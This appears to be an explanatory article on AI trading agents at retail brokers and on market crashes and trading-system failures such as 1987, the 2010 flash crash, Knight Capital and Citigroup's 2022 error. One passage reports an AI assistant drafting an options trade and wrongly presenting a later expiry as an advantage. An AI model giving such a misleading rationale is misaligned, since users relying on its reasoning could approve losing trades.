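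Ten trades may reveal a badly set up agent, but they are a weak test for rarer mistakes. If an agent gets one order in 50 wrong, it has about an 82% chance of completing ten without an error. Interactive Brokers leaves pending orders in place when a customer withdraws the agent's access, so the customer may still buy shares after disconnecting it. A kill switch in the usual sense would cancel those orders too.

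tastytrade's check shows why a confirmation step may not involve a person. The agent must first simulate an order, which gives it a code that is valid for 60 seconds and only for that exact order. An agent therefore can't simulate an order for one share and then send one for a thousand. But the agent itself obtains the code and uses it, so the code doesn't prove that anyone agreed to the trade. tastytrade says so in its own documentation.

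Human approval helps only if the person can spot the mistake. Inskip asked Claude to draft an options trade that would profit if an oil fund rose to $140 within two weeks. Claude chose options that expired a week later than the alternative, partly because they offered an extra week "for the same cost". The extra week was a drawback, because Inskip calculated that if the fund reached $140 just before the earlier expiry, Claude's position would be worth about $6.30, compared with $8.30 for the alternative. She could catch this because the order was only a draft and she has 15 years of industry experience, but a beginner might well have approved it.

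### Who earns from the trades, and who pays for mistakes?

None of the seven brokers charges for connecting an agent, and most charge no commission on shares. They earn money in other ways, and this income often grows as customers trade more. For example, three charge between 50 and 80 cents for each options contract. Brokers also charge interest when customers borrow to trade, and some sell subscriptions.

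US brokers can also earn from "payment for order flow", in which a market maker pays the broker to send it customers' orders. The market maker can afford this because it expects to earn the spread on those orders. Suppose it pays 0.2 cents a share. A customer who buys 100 shares once a month earns the broker 20 cents a month. If the customer's agent makes ten trades of that size every trading day, the broker receives about $42 a month, whether the trades make or lose money.

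A broker has some reason to care about the result, since customers who lose their savings stop trading. Brokers may have introduced agents mainly because customers wanted them or rivals had them. But a broker paid in this way has little reason to discourage an agent that trades too often.

The brokers' terms make customers bear the losses. Robinhood states in its disclosures, "You assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", and says it does not supervise or audit the agents. Its support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did and help settle a dispute, but Robinhood does not promise a refund. tastytrade also holds customers responsible for anything an unattended agent does.

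Under these terms, customers must still give the attention they hoped to save. Robinhood makes customers responsible for monitoring their agents, and warns in the same disclosures that an agent's strategy may move quickly and be hard to monitor or stop in real time. Someone who connects an agent to trade while they are at work can't also watch it. The separate account is therefore more dependable protection than monitoring, because it works even when nobody is watching the agent.

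### Why institutions are more cautious

Institutions use AI widely but give it few investment decisions. ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, received survey responses from 728 firms in 19 countries, and 395 of them reported 847 uses of AI in total. Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* reported that 87% of these uses were internal work such as drafting and 10% were customer relations. Only 3%, or about 25 uses, involved providing investment services. Each firm could list at most three main uses, so the survey may have missed smaller experiments.

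Adoption is higher among traders who manage large share orders. In 2025, the research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich found that 15% of North American share traders at investment firms used their own firm's AI when carrying out trades, and another quarter planned to do so within a year (InvestmentNews, *AI is gaining traction with buy-side equity traders*, 2025). If all of them had done so, the share would have reached about 40% by mid-2026, but such plans often slip. These figures cover execution roles, so they don't measure how many firms let AI choose investments.

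Major US banks now assign AI agents to jobs in trading, treasury (managing the bank's own cash) and wealth management, as Almazora (2026) reported in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, recommend treating banks' claims about AI adoption skeptically, since the banks have no clear definition of adoption and no way to measure its return.

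Banks and funds also have a commercial reason to sound advanced. In a Bloomberg survey of more than 300 senior decision-makers at European financial firms, nearly half thought their firm could lose market share if it fell behind on AI, according to InPublishing's *Bloomberg releases survey results*. Bloomberg sells data and software to such firms, so it benefits if they believe this.

Professional traders interviewed in November 2026 still thought AI agents would not replace them soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*). Both reasons have some merit, though traders have an interest in believing they are hard to replace.

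A rogue trader takes positions without permission, and an agent could do the same much faster. The danger is greater for an institution than for a Robinhood customer because the sums are larger and the money belongs to clients. Fund managers are fiduciaries, meaning they have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests. Okoshi told the bond traders' panel that he could not look clients in the eye and tell them ChatGPT had decided how to trade their money.

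Okoshi doesn't object to automation as such, and said he trusts the factors his firm applies to each trade more than his own eyes. JP Morgan's desk keeps its automated trades predictable by setting the rules beforehand, whereas a language model may respond differently to the same request on different days. The desk also keeps a person responsible for every automated trade. Blonshteyn said "someone owns that trade" even if no one touches it.

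Relationships matter most when an order is too large for the order book. A fund that needs to sell $50 million of one company's bonds may not want to advertise the sale, because buyers would lower their offers. It may call one dealer it trusts to keep quiet and quote a fair price. Coalition Greenwich found that investment firms still judge their brokers on trust and responsiveness, and that clients want people involved where a trade needs judgement. An AI agent could make the same enquiry, but a dealer may be less willing to make an exception for software than for someone it has dealt with for years.

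The investors who hire fund managers may also slow adoption. Institutional Investor's *Agents on the Org Chart* advises pension funds and other large investors to ask what a manager's agents can do, who watches them and whether the kill switch works. A manager who can't answer may lose the client, while a broker's retail customers rarely have that bargaining power.

Some institutions that rely on automation switch it off when markets become turbulent. The TRADE's *Human traders remain relevant in an AI-driven world, experts say* quotes Eden Simmer, head of share trading at the investment firm Pimco, as saying that in periods of high volatility "the first thing you do is you shut the machine off". That may protect Pimco's clients from a program that has never run in such conditions. But when many firms stop their programs at once, their orders disappear from the order book, and anyone who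 still has to sell finds fewer buyers.

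## How did automated trading turn selling into market crashes?

In the earlier order-book example, two investors with borrowed money turned one large sale into a series of forced sales. When many traders follow rules that make them sell after a fall, the same process can move a whole market. How far prices drop depends on how much extra selling a 1% fall sets off, and on how much that selling lowers the price.

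Suppose each 1% fall triggers $1 billion of sales, and there are enough buyers that $1 billion of sales lowers prices by only 0.5%. Bad news that takes 1% off prices then leads to a second fall of 0.5%, a third of 0.25%, and so on. If each 1% fall causes a further fall of k%, an initial fall of d grows to

d + kd + k²d + … = d ÷ (1 − k)

If k is 0.5, the total fall is 2%. If some buyers leave, so that the same $1 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.9%, the total fall is 10%. Once k reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and prices fall until the sellers are finished, new buyers arrive or the exchange stops trading. In a real market, k changes from minute to minute, and it tends to rise during a crash because falling prices give buyers a reason to leave.

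### October 1987: a formula for selling

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. President Reagan appointed a task force under Nicholas Brady, an investment banker, to find out why. The Brady report, published in January 1988, put much of the blame on a technique called portfolio insurance.

Portfolio insurance is a trading formula that a pension fund follows to try to limit its losses, with no insurer involved. Under the formula, the fund sells some shares when prices fall and more if they keep falling, so it has few shares left to lose money on by the time it approaches the largest loss it will accept. Most funds sold index futures instead of the shares themselves, because one futures trade was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares.

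The formula works for one fund as long as somebody else will buy. By 1987, according to the Brady report, funds were using it on between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares. A typical version required a fund to sell about 20% of its shares after prices fell 10%. Prices fell by about 10% in the three trading days before the crash, so these funds should have sold at least $12 billion. They had sold less than $4 billion, which left at least $8 billion still to sell on Monday morning. Other traders knew roughly how the formulas worked, so they had a strong reason to sell first.

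On the Monday, portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures, roughly 40% of the volume excluding trades by the exchange's own market makers. These sales pushed futures prices in Chicago below the value of the shares in New York. Arbitrageurs, who profit from such gaps, bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, which spread the fall to New York. When the New York exchange's order system became overloaded, arbitrageurs could no longer do this reliably. Futures then fell far below share prices, and anyone thinking of buying shares could see that futures traders expected them to get cheaper.

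Portfolio insurers also sold about $2 billion of shares directly, but total sales on the New York Stock Exchange that day were about $21 billion. Most of the share selling therefore didn't follow the formula, though many sellers may have been reacting to prices that it had helped to lower. The trading was also much less automated than the term "program trading" suggests. Computers calculated how much to sell, but people in Chicago's futures pit still shouted the orders to one another.

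### August 2007: many funds with the same shares

When investors have borrowed heavily and own the same assets, their selling can cause large losses even if they aren't following a formula for when to sell. In August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by statistical rules lost heavily within days, while most other investors noticed nothing. The US stock market as a whole rose on two of the three worst days.

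These funds bought shares they expected to do well and "shorted" others, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. A general rise or fall in the market should hardly affect such a fund, since gains on one side offset losses on the other. But the profit on each trade was small, so the funds used a lot of leverage.

Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT had no access to the funds' trades, so for *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same type, which each day buys the previous day's worst performers and shorts the best. Without leverage, it lost 1.16% on Tuesday 7 August, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. With the leverage that Khandani and Lo thought typical, it would have lost about a quarter of its capital by Thursday evening, but only about 7% by Friday evening. A fund whose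 lenders forced it to sell on Thursday therefore did far worse than one that could wait another day.

Khandani and Lo suspect that one large fund or bank trading desk had to sell everything quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. It sold the shares it owned and bought back those it had shorted, which moved both sets of prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds then hit their own loss limits and did the same. In a later study of individual transactions, they also found signs that traders who usually act as market makers began withdrawing money on 8 August.

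Nobody has publicly confirmed who sold first, so this remains an inference. Friday's rebound supports it, because bad news about the companies would not have reversed in a day. Risk managers and lenders probably made many of the decisions to sell. Computers contributed mainly at an earlier stage, when funds that analysed the same data with similar methods ended up owning the same shares.

### 6 May 2010: the flash crash

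On 6 May 2010, the whole US stock market went through a fall and recovery of this kind in about half an hour. Shares had been falling since the morning because of fears about Greek government debt. Chilton, then a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, called the market "skittish all day" in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010). By mid-afternoon, sellers were having trouble finding buyers.

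The CFTC investigated with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares. Their staff published preliminary findings after 12 days and final ones on 30 September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) includes both. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account at length and tests parts of it against the trading records.

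At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund manager, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 "E-mini" futures on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect shares it owned against a further fall. It used a program that set the pace of selling at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, with no price limit or minimum time for completing the sale. According to the regulators, the firm had once taken more than five hours to sell a similar amount, when its traders had also considered the price and the time of day. This time the sale took about 20 minutes.

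A busy market can usually absorb more selling, which makes tying sales to volume seem prudent, but volume also includes trades between traders who don't intend to keep what they buy. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, who hold few contracts at a time and resell them quickly. If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If high-frequency traders raise the total to 40,000 by reselling contracts to one another, the program sells 3,600, even though no new long-term buyer has appeared.

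Other buyers were arbitrageurs, who bought the cheap futures and sold shares or index funds, as arbitrageurs had done in 1987. Between 2:41 and the end of 2:44, the futures and the main fund that tracks the S&P 500 each fell by about 3%.

In the next few seconds the futures market almost ran out of buyers. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but increased their holdings by only about 200. The regulators compared this to a game of "hot potato". FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the price fell by another 1.7% in about 15 seconds. Offers to buy had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million.

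At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading for five seconds because a chain of orders would otherwise have moved the price by more than the six index points allowed. Traders could still send, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then set a new price by auction. Some of the selling pressure eased and buyers returned. The price steadied as soon as trading resumed and began to rise shortly afterwards.

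Individual shares had no such pause, and some kept falling while the futures recovered. Many trading firms' systems had stopped automatically after the sudden price moves, and their staff wanted to check the data before restarting. Firms that usually fill small investors' orders themselves sent most of those orders to the exchanges instead. Many were stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once the price falls to a certain level, so each drop triggered more of them.

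Some of these orders could be matched only with "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that market makers posted to meet a rule that they always quote a price. A few shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. By 3:08, futures had almost returned to their level before the fall.

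### What caused the flash crash?

The regulators' account explains when the fall began and how it spread from futures to shares, but the fund manager's order is less convincing as a complete explanation of how far prices fell. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. It then sold the remaining 40,000 or so even faster, within about six minutes, yet the price rose once other buyers had come back.

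Sources also disagree about how aggressively the program sold. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the program never sent orders that would trade at once against existing offers to buy. If so, it would have waited for buyers to come to it instead of pushing the price down directly. Kirilenko and colleagues cite work by Menkveld and Yueshen, who had data on the order and found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders. That contradicts Nanex, though it also means the other half had some kind of price limit.

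Many people blamed high-frequency traders. Slides on the research by Kirilenko and colleagues, also called *The Flash Crash*, cite a June 2010 survey in which over 80% of US financial advisers to private investors named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as a main cause of the day's turbulence. CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, said that automated trading had helped to stabilise its market, but it earns fees from those traders and so had an interest in that conclusion.

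Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including which accounts bought and sold. They looked for accounts that traded all day but held little at any one time, and classed the 16 most active as High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, as Market Makers. They then compared how each group's holdings moved with prices, second by second, before and during the crash.

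The High Frequency Traders' trading pattern did not change significantly as prices fell, while the Market Makers' did. This is evidence against the idea that high-frequency traders suddenly panicked or fled from the futures market. But their usual behaviour was unhelpful in a crash. On normal days they made 34% of the sales that hit a waiting offer to buy, and their share rose to 55% for the last 100 contracts before the best offer dropped to a lower price. They often took the last contracts at the old price before slower traders could, much like the snipers in the race for speed.

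The High Frequency Traders and Market Makers also had little capacity to hold what the fund manager was selling. As a group, the High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the price reached its low, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Arbitrageurs and similar traders bought most of the difference, but demanded a much lower price. Shortly before the pause, High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further.

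This fits a theory by Huang and Wang that Kirilenko and colleagues discuss, in which a market can crash without bad news. Staying constantly ready to buy costs market makers money, so they keep only enough capacity for ordinary days. When an unusually large sale arrives, they buy only at a price low enough to compensate them for the extra risk. The study by Kirilenko and colleagues therefore explains the size of the fall better than the regulators' narrative does. It doesn't explain why long-term buyers were so scarce that afternoon, and because it covers only futures, it can't explain why some shares sold for a cent.

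A third explanation appeared in April 2015, when US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, with fraud and market manipulation. They accused him of spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel before anyone could trade against them.

Suppose the best offer to buy E-mini futures is at 1,150 points. A spoofer places orders to sell 2,000 contracts slightly above the market price. Other traders' programs detect more sell orders than buy orders and lower their own prices. The spoofer buys from them at 1,149.50, cancels the false orders and sells when the price recovers. Each contract pays $50 per point, so a half-point gain on 100 contracts earns $2,500. Sarao had modified a commercial trading program to keep his false orders a few steps away from the market price, so they moved with it and rarely traded.

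Prosecutors said Sarao's false orders on 6 May came to about $200 million and that he replaced or modified them 19,000 times. They made up at least a fifth of all visible sell orders for long periods. A CFTC investigation found him "at least significantly responsible for the order imbalances" in the futures market, although the 2010 report had not mentioned him. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing.

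His guilty plea establishes that he manipulated the market, but not that he caused the crash. He used similar methods on many other days without a crash, and he cancelled his false orders at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall. The fund manager's order was also about 20 times as large and led to real sales. The false orders may well have discouraged buyers in the hours before the crash, which could partly explain the scarcity of buyers that Kirilenko and colleagues leave unexplained.

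### 15 October 2014: a price that jumped

The same feedback can also drive prices up, as it briefly did on 15 October 2014 in the market for US government bonds, one of the largest and most liquid in the world. Staff of the US Treasury, the CFTC, the SEC and two parts of the Federal Reserve described the episode in *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015).

Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year bonds, which is the annual return to someone who buys at the current price, fell by 16 basis points and then rebounded. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, and this drop corresponds to a price rise of roughly 1.4%. Many shares move that much on a quiet day, but it was extraordinary for these bonds in 12 minutes without news. Disappointing retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier. Over the whole day, the yield moved within a range of 37 basis points, which it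 had exceeded on only three days since 1998, each with a major policy announcement.

Many investors had bet on higher yields, and closing those bets meant buying bonds. The order book had also become thinner. Banks that deal in these bonds widened their spreads or briefly stopped quoting, while high-speed firms that trade with their own money kept quoting but for smaller amounts. Those firms made more than half of the trades. As in 2010, trading volume was very high while the order book could absorb little.

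The agencies found no single cause and no equivalent of the fund manager's order. Trading continued throughout, and spreads stayed narrow for most of the 12 minutes. The episode is therefore better evidence of how quickly a liquid market can become thin than of how a crash begins.

### South Korea, 2026: funds that must sell after a fall

In 2026, South Korean investors could buy new leveraged exchange-traded funds, which have a selling rule built in, much like portfolio insurance. Such a fund trades like a share and aims to deliver a multiple, usually double, of each day's return on a share or an index. In an example from AMRO, an organisation that monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, a fund with $100 of investors' money holds shares and derivatives that gain or lose as much as $200 of shares would. If the share price falls by 1%, the fund loses $2 and has $98 left. It now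 needs a position of $196, but its position is still worth $198, so it has to sell $2. After a 1% rise, it has to buy $2.

For a fund that aims for L times the daily return r and has assets A, the required trade at the end of the day is

L × (L − 1) × A × r

When L is 2, this is 2Ar, which gives the $2 in AMRO's example. The formula also covers inverse funds, which gain when the price falls. When L is −2, the trade is 6Ar, so a $100 inverse fund has to sell $6 after a 1% fall. Both types of fund therefore trade in the same direction, even though their investors are betting against each other.

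On 27 May 2026, 14 leveraged funds and two inverse funds linked to the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix began trading in Seoul. According to AMRO, the funds made up about 40% of the Korean market's total turnover on peak days. The two companies have a large weight in the country's main index, the KOSPI, so a fall in their shares pulls the index down.

On 23 June, the index fell by 9.99%. *Profit-Taking or Leveraged Liquidation* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site The Paper, describes how a slight fall after the market opened, following losses in US technology shares, later became a crash. The exchange halted all share trading for 20 minutes at 2:33 p.m., when the index was down 8.11%, but the index fell further after the halt. SK Hynix shares closed 12.47% lower. A fund that promised double their return and started the day with $100 million would have had to sell about $25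 million of exposure, much of it near the close.

Other traders can calculate a fund's required sales in advance. If a fund must sell $25 million of shares near the close, a fast trader can sell first and buy back from the fund at a lower price. AMRO notes that this may make the price move larger.

The Bank of Korea warned in early July that the funds could amplify price swings (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026, *BOK joins warnings over Samsung, SK hynix leveraged ETFs*). On 28 July, the index fell another 10.84%. *'Black Tuesday'* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026) attributes the fall to a worldwide sell-off in chip shares and fears of Chinese competition. By 30 July, the index was below 5,600, down from a peak of about 9,000 in June. Citi estimated that small investors had lost about $38.7 billion on the funds in a month (Lee Yeon-woo, 2026, *Leveraged ETF fiasco weighs on Lee administration's economic team*).

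It is unclear how much of the fall the funds caused. Their combined assets were less than 1% of the two companies' market value. Even if they had all promised double returns, a 12% fall would have required sales of less than 0.24% of that value. But the funds have to find buyers in the last minutes of a bad day, when there may be few buy orders. AMRO notes that investors in leveraged funds often buy after a fall, which can offset some of the funds' selling.

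Eric Balchunas, who analyses such funds at Bloomberg, argued that the underlying cause was worldwide demand for memory-chip shares, and that leveraged funds were only one way of buying them. He also thought Korea was a poor place for such funds because its shares are less liquid than those in larger markets. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief and an early advocate of the funds, also denied that they were solely responsible and pointed to how actively small investors trade.

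Central banks have since concluded that the funds made the falls worse. In September, the Bank of Korea listed the surge in leveraged investment among the reasons for larger price swings (Han, 2026, *Bank of Korea: Surge in Leveraged ETF Investment Widened Share-Price Swings*). The bank added that leveraged bets placed abroad on Korean shares had led to more hedging trades in Seoul. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites the episode as evidence that rebalancing by leveraged funds can amplify falls in share prices, though little of the damage spread to other markets. Neither bank claims that the funds started the fall, which is consistent with what Balchunas said.

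### Would it have happened without computers?

Stock markets crashed long before trading was automated. The Dow fell by 12.8% on 28 October 1929 and by 11.7% the next day. Many investors had bought shares with borrowed money, so falling prices forced sales, as in the earlier order-book example. On 28 May 1962, the Dow fell by 5.7%, then recovered within days. People handled the orders by hand, and the ticker that printed prices ran so late that investors did not know what their shares were worth.

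The crash of 1987 also hit markets without automated trading. The economist Richard Roll compared 23 countries in *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988) and found that share prices fell in all of them that month, and by more than 20% in 19 of them. Prices fell further on average in countries without computer-directed trading than in those with it. The economist Robert Shiller surveyed investors in the week of the crash, and their answers suggested that they had reacted mostly to the fall in prices, not to any particular news. People can evidently create the same feedback between falling prices and selling without following a formula.

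Roll's comparison is strong evidence that portfolio insurance was not necessary for a crash in 1987, but weaker evidence that it did no harm, since a steep fall in New York could have frightened investors in Sydney or London.

It is also unclear whether automation has made breakdowns more common. Cheng Gao and Bruce Mizrach studied US shares from 1993 to 2011 and found sudden breakdowns in trading in every year. Apart from the financial crisis, these became less frequent after new trading rules took effect in the mid-2000s, while trading became faster and more automated. Their count of individual breakdowns was not unusual in 2010, but it doesn't show how many shares broke down at the same time, as more than 300 did on 6 May that year.

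Automation clearly made selling faster. A pension fund that would buy shares at a 5% discount may need an hour to decide, but on 6 May 2010 the lowest futures prices lasted only seconds. The regulators thought long-term buyers might have been unable to respond to such fast price moves. In the earlier formula, fast selling raises k because slower buyers can't take part. Their absence also explains why prices recovered so quickly, since they still had their money when trading steadied. After the 1987 crash, the Dow took about two years to regain its previous peak.

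After the flash crash, US exchanges cancelled trades made at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, but an investor whose stop-loss order had sold at half the 2:40 price had to accept the loss.

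## How did single faulty systems and false signals disrupt markets?

The funds that sold in 1987 and 2010 meant to sell. Markets have also moved because one firm's software sent orders nobody intended, a trader filled in the wrong box, or a news report was false.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a routine update to SMARS cost the firm more than $460 million.

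Knight wrote code to take part in a trading programme for small investors that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. To switch on the new code, Knight reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, so any server without the new code would start Power Peg instead.

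SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician copied the new code to only seven of them. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check, so nobody noticed.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, a server that received an order for 100 shares kept sending orders long after it had traded 100.

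On 1 August, Power Peg processed 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. This left it with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and short positions of another $3.15 billion. Closing these positions cost more than $10 million for every minute the fault had lasted.

Knight had several chances to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The market opened at 9:30 with the fault still in place.

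The unwanted shares then piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it didn't show the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. On average, Knight's positions grew by almost $150 million a minute, so they would have passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for anyone watching a screen to enforce the limit.

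An automatic limit on the size of the account's position could have reduced Knight's loss. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, and at that rate a $2 million position would have cost it $140,000. The account also held other trades temporarily, so a limit that low might have interrupted normal business, but even a $100 million limit would have reduced the loss to about $7 million. The faulty code received 212 orders that morning and sent out millions, and the SEC also points out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it.

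Knight had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still contained Power Peg and began sending unwanted orders too.

Parts of Knight had better protection; for example, one trading group's software automatically shut down certain strategies when their results breached set limits. The firm had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

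Knight's owners bore the loss, which also left the firm with capital problems. In July 2013 its parent company merged with GETCO, another trading firm. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to markets. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Other traders gained or lost by chance, because some sold to Knight at inflated prices and others bought at those prices.

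### The false tweet of 23 April 2013

Knight's software sent the wrong orders even though its information about the market was correct. In April 2013, traders' systems worked as intended but received false news. Hackers had taken over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama.

The Dow fell by about 143 points, or 1%, after a tweet from AP's hacked account, then quickly recovered, MPR News reported that day in *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). The S&P 500 companies briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Fox Business' *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack*. *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016) reports that the tweet appeared at 1:07:50 p.m. New York time and that a Toronto fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by 0.95% in just over two minutes.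 At 1:10:02 an AP reporter tweeted that hackers had taken over the account, and the fund's price rose again as fast as it had fallen.

Many people in the market blamed automated trading. Some firms did use news-reading programs, which relied on services that score each word as positive or negative and add up the scores. A sentence containing "explosions", "White House" and "injured" would presumably score very badly.

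The evidence that such programs started the fall is weak. Eric Hunsader of Nanex, the data company that also examined the 2010 crash, found no reaction from high-frequency firms until 15 seconds after the tweet, although most trading algorithms respond within thousandths of a second. Gandel (2013) reports in *Tweet Retreat* that Hunsader concluded that people probably made the first trades and that programs designed to follow the market then joined in.

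The delay doesn't rule out news-reading programs. Hunsader himself thought some programs may have taken in the bad news and then sold faster than usual once prices began to fall. Outsiders can't check this, because trading firms keep their algorithms secret. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* cites this secrecy and the speed of events as reasons why causal claims about the episode are hard to make.

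Two existing safeguards did not help. AP controlled who could post from its account, but the hackers got past this after sending deceptive emails to its staff. Exchanges had circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far too fast, but a 1% fall was too small to trigger them.

Traders could also have waited for a second source, but if the report had been true, a fund with $100 million of shares would have lost almost $1 million by waiting two minutes. A trader who expects others to sell at once has a strong reason not to check.

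Baldauf and Mollner studied who lost money in Toronto, where the exchange's records show which brokerage was on each side of most trades. In the first 20 seconds after the tweet, brokerages with fast clients cancelled their out-of-date offers, which left slower brokerages with more of the unprofitable trades. The fast brokerages were then first to post offers at the new prices, where trades were more profitable.

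A faster brokerage earned only about 79 Canadian cents a second more than a slower one from its waiting orders, or roughly C$110 over the whole period. Baldauf and Mollner also valued every trade at the price just before the first denial. A slow market maker who bought shares too early and kept them would have recovered the loss a few minutes later.

People who sold near the bottom could not recover in this way. Chilton (2013), in *Meltdown Moments*, gave no figures but thought high-frequency traders had probably profited both on the way down and on the way up, while others "got caught, lost money and then couldn't get back in". He also suggested tougher cybersecurity rules for trading firms, according to the Associated Press' *US regulators looking at dealing with social media* (2013). Such rules would not have covered the hacked account, because it belonged to a news agency.

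US prosecutors later charged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Syria's government, with a hacking conspiracy that included the false tweet. The US Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* describes the tweet as one of a series of attacks and does not suggest that the group was trying to profit from the market's fall.

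### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading business made a much larger error than Knight's, but its controls stopped most of it. Two UK regulators fined the firm: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises their financial soundness. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the mistaken order through the firm's systems.

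A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The order form accepted a dollar value or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the value, but looked at a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, that was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

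A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. Some were hard blocks, which stopped an order whatever the trader did. Most were soft blocks, which the trader could override all at once without scrolling down. One soft block applied to baskets worth more than $100 million in total, but because the price feed was down, its message showed no value, only that market data was missing. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final window that showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

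| What happened to the order | Number of shares affected | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| The trader entered it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution program rejected part of it | 7 | $7 billion |
| The execution program suspended part of it during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest could still trade until the trader cancelled it | 42 | $24.6 billion |

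By the time the trader cancelled the order, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes. That is 24 times the intended amount, but less than 1% of what reached the execution program. Automation made the human mistake less harmful because the program was designed to spread the sales over the day and never offered the whole amount at once.

Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. The regulators say only that the sales "coincided" with the fall, not how much of it Citigroup caused. Other traders may well have sold when they saw prices dropping.

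Citigroup also employed staff to spot such errors. The team that normally monitored the desk's orders was on leave, and another desk had taken over its work eight minutes before the trader sent the order. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. Its staff were phoning colleagues and reading newswires to find out why the market had fallen.

A separate team watched for signs of disorderly trading, but its software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. When nobody replied, it followed up four hours later.

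The trader found the mistake at 9:07, when another system showed that the desk had sold hundreds of millions of dollars more than it should have. Cancelling the order took several attempts and another three minutes.

The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup had introduced one at its equivalent New York desk in 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but had never done so in London. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Citigroup had loosened that limit from 5% to 15% during the market turbulence of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

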